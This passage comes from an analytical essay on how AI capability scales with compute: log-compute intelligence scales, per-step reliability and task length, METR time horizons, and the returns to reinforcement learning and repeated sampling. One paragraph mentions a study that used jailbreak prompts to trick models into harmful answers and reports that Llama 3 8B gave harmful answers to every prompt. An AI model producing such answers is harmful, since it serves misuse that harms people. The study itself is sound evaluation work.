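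The post concludes that intelligence is the logarithm of effective compute. The reason it gives for this scale is simplicity, since success curves plotted against log compute are symmetrical and about equally wide. On an ordinary axis, they would be lopsided and would get wider as compute grew.

If this is right, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases in compute, far more than better chips and algorithms seem likely to supply. But according to the post, a 100-point lead would be enough for an AI system to reliably beat human opponents in a contest where intelligence matters. A 50-point gain would take the chance of success on a typical question from 10% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 81, so a 100-point lead would multiply them by 81², or about 6,600.

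The figure of 50 is very rough. The post compares whole benchmarks for AI with single questions for people, and a benchmark of mixed difficulty takes longer to master than any one of its questions. If AI models typically mastered a single question in half an order of magnitude, the same argument would give 100 points. But the most direct evidence in the post suggests a lower figure, because AI models' scores on an IQ test kept off the internet rose by only 15 to 20 points a year. The author treats this as a lower bound because AI models are much better at some kinds of question than others. Still, it is close to Redwood Research's estimate of one standard deviation per tenfold increase.

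The link to IQ is also weaker than it looks. Most of the common IQ scales are built by ranking people and fitting the ranks to a bell curve, so their points need not be proportional to log odds. The author later conceded that the analogy holds only for IQ tests based on item response theory.

Critics of the post point out that loss follows a power law in compute, and that Huang and colleagues found test scores track loss almost linearly. Together, these would make returns worse than logarithmic. The author replied that the linear relationship holds only over a short range, and that the full S-shaped curve is symmetrical when scores are plotted against minus the log of the reducible loss. That measure rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute, so a power law in loss is compatible with intelligence growing logarithmically. It doesn't prove that intelligence grows this way, because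 loss can be converted into other measures just as easily.

The author rejects one of these, the reciprocal of the reducible loss, arguing that it would have meant a huge acceleration in intelligence over the past five years, when effective compute grew about 100,000-fold and progress looked fairly steady. But under the corrected Chinchilla law, that increase in compute raises the reciprocal only about eightfold, or roughly 50% a year. Growth at that rate would be hard to rule out just by watching AI models improve. The argument is much stronger against the idea that intelligence is proportional to compute.

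The objection that test designers shape the curves applies to this argument too. Item response theory partly answers it by using the scores of models that took several tests to estimate how hard each test is and how wide a range of ability it covers. This method assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, and it needs plenty of overlap between the sets of models that took each test. When a benchmark has few useful scores, Epoch AI's method pulls its slope towards the average. If a new, hard benchmark covers a narrow range of ability, the fit may then treat that range as wider than it is and exaggerate the progress of models whose scores on it rise. A straight line on the ECI chart is better evidence than a run of percentage scores, but it could still partly reflect the choice of tests.

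### When a scale is more than a convention

The most general objection is that any increasing transformation of an ability scale is equally valid. Replacing ability θ with e^θ turns logarithmic returns into a power law. If the formula that predicts scores from ability is rewritten to match, every predicted score stays the same, so no benchmark result could favour one scale over the other.

Even the choice of log odds is partly a convention. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line fitted the data about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the curve. Going from 90% to 99% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 59% on the straight line, but more than six times as much on the logistic curve.

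One reason to prefer a scale would be that a step on it means the same everywhere. Under the Elo model, equal rating gaps should give equal odds of winning, which can be tested. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 4 to 1. If A beats C at only 3 to 1, no set of Elo ratings can fit all three results. A successful test rules out most transformations of the scale, because few scales describe the results so simply. It doesn't rule out strength, which describes them just as simply using ratios instead of differences. So even a perfect fit leaves open whether returns are logarithmic or follow a power law.

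ECI doesn't meet this standard, because its benchmarks have different slopes. A 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. A set of benchmarks with equal slopes would fix that, but the scale would still measure success on benchmark questions, which may not be proportional to anything else that people want from AI.

A scale is also somewhat more credible if it predicts results that were not used to build it. Kearns built a model in which size influences a few abilities, and those abilities influence scores, while allowing for measurement error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method did. This is good evidence that the abilities are real in some sense, but the predictions would be the same if the scale were transformed and the formula adjusted to match.

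Temperature once had the same problem. Thermometers filled with different liquids showed the same object as hotter, but not by exactly the same amount. Thermodynamics eventually provided a scale that didn't depend on the liquid, but AI has no comparable theory of ability.

Whether each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks by the same factor is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on what we call the logarithm of those odds. The same is true of whether the factor is shrinking towards 1, as the Llama and Qwen figures suggest. But to judge how much a given improvement in the odds matters, we need a measure whose units mean something outside the test, such as hours of work or money.

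## How small gains in reliability lengthen the tasks a model can finish

One way to measure a model's ability is by the length of the tasks it can finish, in hours of work. Writing a program can take hundreds of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. The length of task a model can finish therefore depends on how often it fails at a single step, and this length can multiply while the model's score on single questions barely changes.

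### From failure rate to task length

Suppose that a task has n steps, that every step has to be right, and that the model gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened before. It finishes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 gives the longest task that it finishes half the time:

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

When failures are rare, ln(p) is very close to −q, where q = 1 − p is the failure rate, so n is about 0.69/q. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the task length.

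| Success per step | Failure rate | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest task it can finish ten times longer. The same improvement would add less than a point to its score on a test of single steps, and most people would call that test saturated.

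If the failure rate falls as C^(−a), where C is compute, the length of the tasks a model can finish grows as C^a. This growth is linear only if a is 1, in which case doubling compute halves the failure rate.

Krajewski and colleagues' fits imply exponents of about 0.13 to 0.37 for test scores, which suggests a much slower decline. If the failure rate per step fell at these rates, each doubling of compute would let a model finish tasks 9% to 29% longer. This is only a rough guide, since a benchmark question isn't a step in a longer task.

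### What the forum argument gets right

*Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* makes the same two assumptions, that steps succeed independently and that all must succeed. If accuracy per step, x, rises by a small amount Δx, the success rate on a task of k steps rises by about kx^(k−1)Δx. With 100 steps, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.1% raises the success rate from 36.6% to 40.5%.

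The post described this growth as exponential. A commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that x^k is a polynomial in x, and that it would be more useful to fix the success rate at some level c and solve for the length, k = ln(c)/ln(x). The post's author accepted the correction. The feasible length grows faster than linearly when x rises steadily and, unlike a percentage score, has no upper limit.

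The post initially assumes that accuracy rises by a fixed number of points with each doubling of compute, which can't hold near 100%. If a model with a 1% failure rate improved by 0.1 points per doubling, its feasible length would rise from 69 steps to 77, 86 and 99 over the first three doublings, reach 693 after nine and become infinite after the tenth. Nostalgebraist suggested working with log odds instead. If the log odds of success rise by a fixed amount with each doubling, a high-performing model's failure rate shrinks by a nearly constant percentage each time, and feasible length again follows a power law.

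### When failures are not constant

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long tasks that need no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of words paired with whole numbers, and at each turn it had to look up one or more words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

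But accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and making the model larger didn't solve the problem. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it and could also execute far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 executed over 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

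The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure an exponent for compute. The decline in accuracy it found also shows that the simple formula can be too optimistic. Suppose the expected number of fatal errors in the first n steps is proportional to n^m × C^(−a). The feasible length then grows as C^(a/m). If the failure rate is constant, m is 1 and the exponent is a. If the failure rate rises in proportion to the number of steps already taken, m is 2 and the exponent halves, so a tenfold cut in errors lengthens tasks only 3.2-fold. If a model mostly fails early, for example because it misunderstands the task, m is below 1 and the exponent is higher than a.

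Models can also correct their own mistakes. A model that repairs nine errors in ten can finish tasks ten times as long, ignoring the extra steps the repairs take. If models repair the same share of errors at every scale, the exponent stays the same. If the unrepaired share also falls as a power of compute, C^(−b), the exponent rises to a + b, which could make returns linear (a + b = 1) even if both improvements are modest.

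A failure rate that compute can't reduce would limit the length of tasks a model can finish reliably. If ambiguous instructions or faulty tools ruin one step in a thousand however good the model is, it will fail more than half the time on tasks longer than about 693 steps. The returns to compute, measured in task length, would then eventually be worse than logarithmic.

### Deriving length from prediction error

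Barnett and Besiroglu's *The Direct Approach* (2023), published by Epoch AI, links length to loss without counting steps. It describes a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge couldn't tell a model's whole report from a competent person's, the model could presumably do the task of writing one.

An ideal judge would know how likely a person and the model each were to write every token. Each token multiplies the odds that a person wrote the text by the ratio of those two probabilities. On human text, the logarithm of this ratio averages L − E, because the model's loss on the text is L and the loss of a perfect predictor is E. After n tokens, the log odds have therefore shifted by about n(L − E). A judge who starts with even odds and wants odds of 9 to 1 needs about

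n = ln(9)/(L − E) = 2.2/(L − E)

tokens. The length varies as one over the reducible loss.

Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the ideal judge needs 4.5 tokens at 10²¹ FLOP and 47 at 5 × 10²⁶. Real judges need much more text because they are far less perceptive. If they need a fixed multiple of the ideal judge's length, the length they need also grows by 13% with each doubling of compute, as does the reciprocal of the reducible loss.

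A model doesn't have to write exactly like a person to do useful work, so it may manage much longer tasks than this measure implies.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person to complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

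A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

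METR calculates a horizon by fitting a logistic curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the human time for a task, the odds of success are (h/t)^b, where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Comparing a model's 80% and 50% horizons tests the assumption of a constant failure rate. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Occasional failures on very easy tasks explain part of the gap. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours.

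Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. When a model fails a task near its 50% horizon, the reason is therefore often that the task contains something it can't do, rather than that it was unlucky at one of many similar steps.

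METR also tried a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as most of the logistic versions. If the 80% horizon on such a curve is a tenth of the 50% horizon, m in the formula above is about 0.5, and the exponent for length is about twice the exponent for errors. This could help explain why horizons have grown faster than test accuracy alone would suggest, but only if more compute reduces errors in the same proportion at every task length.

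### Why steady growth implies a power law

Compute and time horizons have both grown exponentially since 2019. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show what this implies about the returns to compute. Their model starts with two equations:

Y = F(AC),

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−u) × E^v.

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier for better algorithms, so AC is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, not the loss floor as before. The positive exponent u determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and the positive exponent v determines how much extra compute helps to find them.

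Write g for the growth rate of each quantity, and γ for the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Differentiating the logarithm of the first equation gives

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A).

Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^v/A^u. If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, algorithms settle into steady growth when E^v and A^u grow equally fast, so g_A = (v/u)g_E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if compute keeps growing as fast as it has so far, the gap between g_A and this steady rate halves within months.

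They then assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a company's research compute. Both therefore grow at the same rate, g, and

g_Y = γ(1 + v/u)g.

Since g_Y and g have both been constant, γ must have been constant too, even though effective compute rose by many orders of magnitude. A constant γ means that ln Y rises in a straight line with ln(AC), which gives

Y = k(AC)^γ.

So F is a power law. METR's horizons have multiplied as compute has grown exponentially. If F were logarithmic, they would have grown by only a fixed number of minutes each year.

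The proof shows that an exponent exists but not how large it is. Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's research compute, estimated from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, against the horizons of its models. The two grew at almost the same rate. But a company with more compute both trains bigger models and runs more experiments that improve its algorithms. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore γ(1 + v/u), while the return to training compute with fixed methods is only γ, so the similar growth rates don't imply linear returns to training compute.

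The derivation leaves out human and AI researchers, so it rules out by assumption a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. Adding human researchers as a second input makes little difference. With estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simple version.

The assumption of constant growth now looks less secure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period, but every 131 days for models since 2023. If horizon growth sped up and compute growth did not, either γ increased or algorithms improved faster than the model allows, and the proof doesn't show which.

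### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues also looked for the power law within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Only the Llama models were tested directly on METR's tasks, and less carefully than usual. The other horizons were estimated from benchmark scores.

If the horizon follows a power law in compute, its logarithm should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the points levelled off at the top.

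One possible cause is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. To adjust for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate each model's loss, then calculated the compute needed to reach that loss with the best balance of model size and data. R² rose to 0.949 when they used this figure instead of actual compute.

Their estimate of γ is about 0.454, so doubling training compute makes the horizon about 37% longer, and a tenfold increase makes it 2.8 times as long. Doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

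Some flattening remained after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues let the slope change with compute, it fell as compute grew, and R² rose to 0.972. Their formula for ln Y was from the same Box–Cox family as before, with an exponent below zero. Taken literally, it gives the horizon a ceiling, so returns would become worse than logarithmic after enough doublings. But an extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat, and Whitfill and colleagues consider two model families too few to be decisive. The ECI gains for Llama 3.1 also shrank, but that isn't independent confirmation, since both results involve the same models.

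### Whether returns are linear or better

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared METR's horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates across many models. Ten times the compute went with about five times the task length, an exponent of 0.694, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.73). For just the four GPT models with data, the exponent was 0.509, so ten times the compute went with 3.2 times the task length.

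According to the post, these figures mix extra compute with better methods. Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon. Horizon length tracked release date more closely than compute, as one would expect if methods were improving quickly.

Dividing the growth rate of the horizon by the growth rate of compute gives higher exponents. The latest figures in METR's results file, which Poleg charts on *Old/New*, give a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The table includes these and METR's January 2026 figure of 89 days since 2024. It is based on compute growing fivefold a year, and shows the effect of adding a threefold or tenfold yearly gain from better algorithms.

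| Trend | Doubling time of the horizon | Exponent on compute alone | Exponent on effective compute, threefold gain | Exponent on effective compute, tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 188 days | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | 1.22 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.77 | 1.05 | 0.73 |

The second row shows where the case for super-linear returns comes from. Task length doubles every 129 days, or 2.8 times a year, while compute grows fivefold a year, which is only 2.3 doublings. The exponent on compute alone stays between 1.1 and 1.4 across Epoch AI's range for compute growth, from fourfold to sixfold a year. METR's uncertainty about the trend changes the exponent more. The interval for its similar 131-day estimate, from 107 to 161 days, gives exponents from 1.5 down to just below 1.

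But an exponent based on compute alone also includes gains that came from other improvements. If training compute had stayed level while better methods doubled the horizon, the same division would give an infinite return. Dividing by effective compute removes this error and lowers the exponent for the trend since 2023 to between 0.5 and 0.72. Returns on that trend would be linear only if algorithms had improved about 1.4-fold a year, less than even the twofold gain at the bottom of Ho's range.

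The trend since 2024 is the strongest evidence for linear returns, because it gives an exponent of 1.05 if we assume a threefold gain from algorithms. But it covers a short period in which companies introduced models trained to reason at length. If that change brought a larger gain than an ordinary year of progress in algorithms, the exponent is lower. With Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain, it is 0.73.

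Whitfill and colleagues' exponent of 0.454 comes from models built with the same methods, so it doesn't depend on a guess about algorithmic progress. They worked backward from it to estimate that algorithms yield a gain of about 3.5-fold per year, with an interval from 1.9 to 37. All of these exponents are above zero, and most are well below 1. On the present evidence, the time horizon grows faster than the logarithm of compute but more slowly than compute.

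### The difficulty of measuring long tasks

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 that take at least 8 hours, METR has timed people on only five and relies on estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon and describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

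An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the exponent. Errors that grow with task length do affect it, but they may be fairly small compared with the total growth in horizons. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves shortens recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The 50% horizon grew from 3.6 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is about 7.6 doublings. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 35% would remove only 0.6 of those doublings.

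ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would understate the length of long tasks, and the true growth would be faster than estimated.

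It's also unclear whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easier range after GPT-4, which could have inflated the growth rate since 2023. But growth continued beyond that range, with METR's estimates rising from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months later. That is a doubling roughly every 113 days, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

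METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but from very different starting lengths.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons implied by the chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted ECI scores into METR horizons rather than measuring them directly, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. A constant gap would leave the exponent unchanged, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the exponent for everyday research work is lower than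 the one for METR's tasks.

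## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on answering

The scaling laws for loss describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and for answering. Reinforcement learning trains the model further by letting it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. When answering, a finished model can use more compute by writing out a longer chain of reasoning first or by attempting the same problem many times.

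### Learning by trial and reward

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. The model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answers. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. If all 16 attempts get the same result, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

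The method therefore works best on problems of medium difficulty. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 15% of the time. At a 99% success rate, a group contains a failure just as rarely. This is one reason to expect an S-shaped curve, with progress slow at first, while the model nearly always fails, and slow again once it nearly always succeeds.

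The feedback is also sparse. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning gives one score for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation from reinforcement learning as from pre-training. Companies could accept this inefficiency because they started with small amounts of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 100,000 GPU-hours of it (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute.

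### The o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for strong high-school mathematics students. One chart plots accuracy against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute spent on answering. Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis, and the points on each lie close to a straight line.

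Ord compared the slopes over the hundredfold increase in compute that each axis covers. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more compute for answering, but only from about 33% to 66% with more compute for reinforcement learning. He then checked the reinforcement learning slope against a later chart that covers o1 and its successor o3 on another version of the exam. The table includes the gain per doubling that his readings imply.

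| Where the compute went | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Average gain per doubling (points) | Odds of success multiplied per doubling by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 9.0 | 1.52 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 5.0 | 1.23 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 4.7 | 1.26 |

Ord concludes that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much compute if it is spent on reinforcement learning, and 100 times as much if it is spent on answering. The reinforcement learning figure depends on how one extends the o1 line. It is about 4,300 if accuracy keeps rising by a fixed number of percentage points per doubling of compute. If the odds of a correct answer keep rising by a fixed factor instead, it is about 11,000, because accuracy then rises more slowly near both ends of the range.

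Ord interprets the straight lines as the middle of an S-curve, so returns in percentage points are roughly logarithmic between scores of 20% and 80% and worse than logarithmic above that. If the odds kept rising at the same rate, another hundredfold increase in answering compute would raise the score from 80% to 98.5%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 60 points from the previous hundredfold increase.

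Later models give a rough check. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores. On two other benchmarks, GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but Ord is guessing at the size of that increase. His rule of thumb is that ten times the reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as three times the answering compute.

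### How far the slopes can be trusted

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord is reading slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI later published a version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which weakens the second objection and confirms the hundredfold span. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the compute axis on the o3 chart must show reinforcement learning compute, not total training compute, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pre-training missing.

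Epoch AI's better objection is that the slope depends on the method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a standard algorithm, although the experiments were at far smaller scales than o1 and o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. The 10,000-fold figure therefore applies to OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025, and later methods may well do better.

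Ord's comparison with pre-training is much less certain. He cites estimates by Jones and by Epoch AI that a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute has about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in answering compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as answering for the same gain, he estimates that it would need a millionfold increase. This estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the slopes. If better methods doubled the slope for reinforcement learning, the required increase would fall to a thousandfold.

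A commenter on *How well does RL scale*, the LessWrong version of Ord's essay, pointed out that sparse feedback alone can't explain a low slope. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training at every level of performance, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift to the right but keep the same slope. The curve gets flatter only if the inefficiency grows as training goes on.

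Longer attempts would have that effect. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of the number of training steps, s, and the length of each attempt grows as s^w. The total compute then grows as s^(w+1), so

ln s = ln C/(w + 1) + a constant.

Returns to compute are still logarithmic, but each doubling adds only 1/(w + 1) as much as it would if attempts stayed the same length. Ord replied that attempts lengthened roughly linearly during DeepSeek's training of R1, from 500 tokens to about 9,000, which makes w equal to 1, so each doubling adds half as much. The commenter expected the remaining gap to narrow as companies invested in better training problems, and guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, well short of a million-fold.

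Another commenter questioned whether the two kinds of compute can replace each other at all. A model with little reinforcement learning may stop improving long before it reaches the level of a well-trained one, however long it thinks. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning lets models use longer reasoning, and thinks most of its benefit comes from this. If the commenter is right, Ord's exchange rate can hold only where both models are still improving with more answering compute.

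### Many attempts at the same problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is close to kp while k is small compared with 1/p, so it grows roughly in proportion to k. The chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially, so each doubling of k squares it. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 47% after 64 attempts, 72% after 128 and 99.4% after 512.

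Average success rates on benchmarks rise much more slowly than this. Earlier researchers had found that minus the logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the spread in difficulty among the problems. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems are ones where p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is below about 1/k. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many very hard problems there are.

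Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems is Mp^(b−1), where M and b are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the average failure rate after many attempts is about

∫ e^(−kp) × M p^(b−1) dp.

Substituting u = kp takes k out of the integral and leaves

M Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. Every doubling of attempts now multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−b), even though each single problem yields exponentially fast.

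In both columns of the example below, a single attempt succeeds a third of the time on average. In the last column, the share of problems that a single attempt has a chance below x of solving is √x, so b is 0.5, and for one problem in ten that chance is below 1%.

| Attempts | Solved if every problem has a one-in-three chance | Solved if the chances vary, with many near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
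| 4 | 80.2% | 59.4% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 78.3% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 89.0% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 94.5% |
| 1,024 | Almost 100% | 97.2% |

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a density of this kind near zero produces the power law and that, under mild regularity conditions, the power law requires such a density. Both results apply to large numbers of independent attempts and assume that the model's chance of success is continuously distributed across problems. They therefore don't cover a benchmark where the model has no chance of solving some fixed share of the problems. On such a benchmark, the success rate would level off below 100%.

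They tested the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts meant to trick AI systems into harmful answers. Success on individual items followed the exponential formula, and the chances of success on a single attempt had the predicted spread. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that gave a harmful answer to every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. Its failure rate fell faster than any power law because no very hard prompts remained to slow the average decline.

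The power law has the same form as Krajewski and colleagues' formula for test scores, with attempts in place of training compute. Where it holds, each doubling of attempts adds less than the previous one once the success rate passes about 37%, so returns are worse than logarithmic over most of the range from 0 to 100%. With b = 0.5, each doubling eventually adds about 71% as much as the previous one.

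These results count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt. On AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt and 83% when it took the most common answer from 64, a gain of only about 1.5 points per doubling of attempts. Choosing among 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring program raised the score to 93%. In a programming olympiad, a version of o1 scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, because the contest's tests identified the programs that worked.

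Reinforcement learning changes how a model's chances of success are spread across problems, and it doesn't always help when the model gets many attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after training on mathematics. Most often, the trained model did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. It relied on fewer strategies, an average of 2.7 per question instead of 3.2, and some problems needed a strategy it had neglected. On BoxNet, a task where the original model rarely succeeded, training raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

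### Ceilings on reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of how reinforcement learning scales, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training, and fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The formula is the logistic curve used earlier for test scores, with a different floor and ceiling.

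Researchers fitted a curve to the results of a model with 8 billion parameters, using the run up to 50,000 GPU-hours but ignoring roughly the first 1,500. They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the later results closely followed the prediction. The test covers one doubling of compute, while the whole range from 1,500 to 100,000 covers about six. For a larger model, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked it up to 45,000.

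The best recipe had a fitted ceiling of 61%, plus or minus two points. In comparison runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, its steepness, B, was about 2. At that steepness, a model achieves 20% of its possible gain by half of C_mid, 50% by C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid. Past C_mid, returns are worse than logarithmic, and each doubling soon adds about a quarter as much as the one before. Pre-training gains shrink far more slowly in Krajewski and colleagues' fits, where each doubling eventually adds 77% to 91% as much as the one before.

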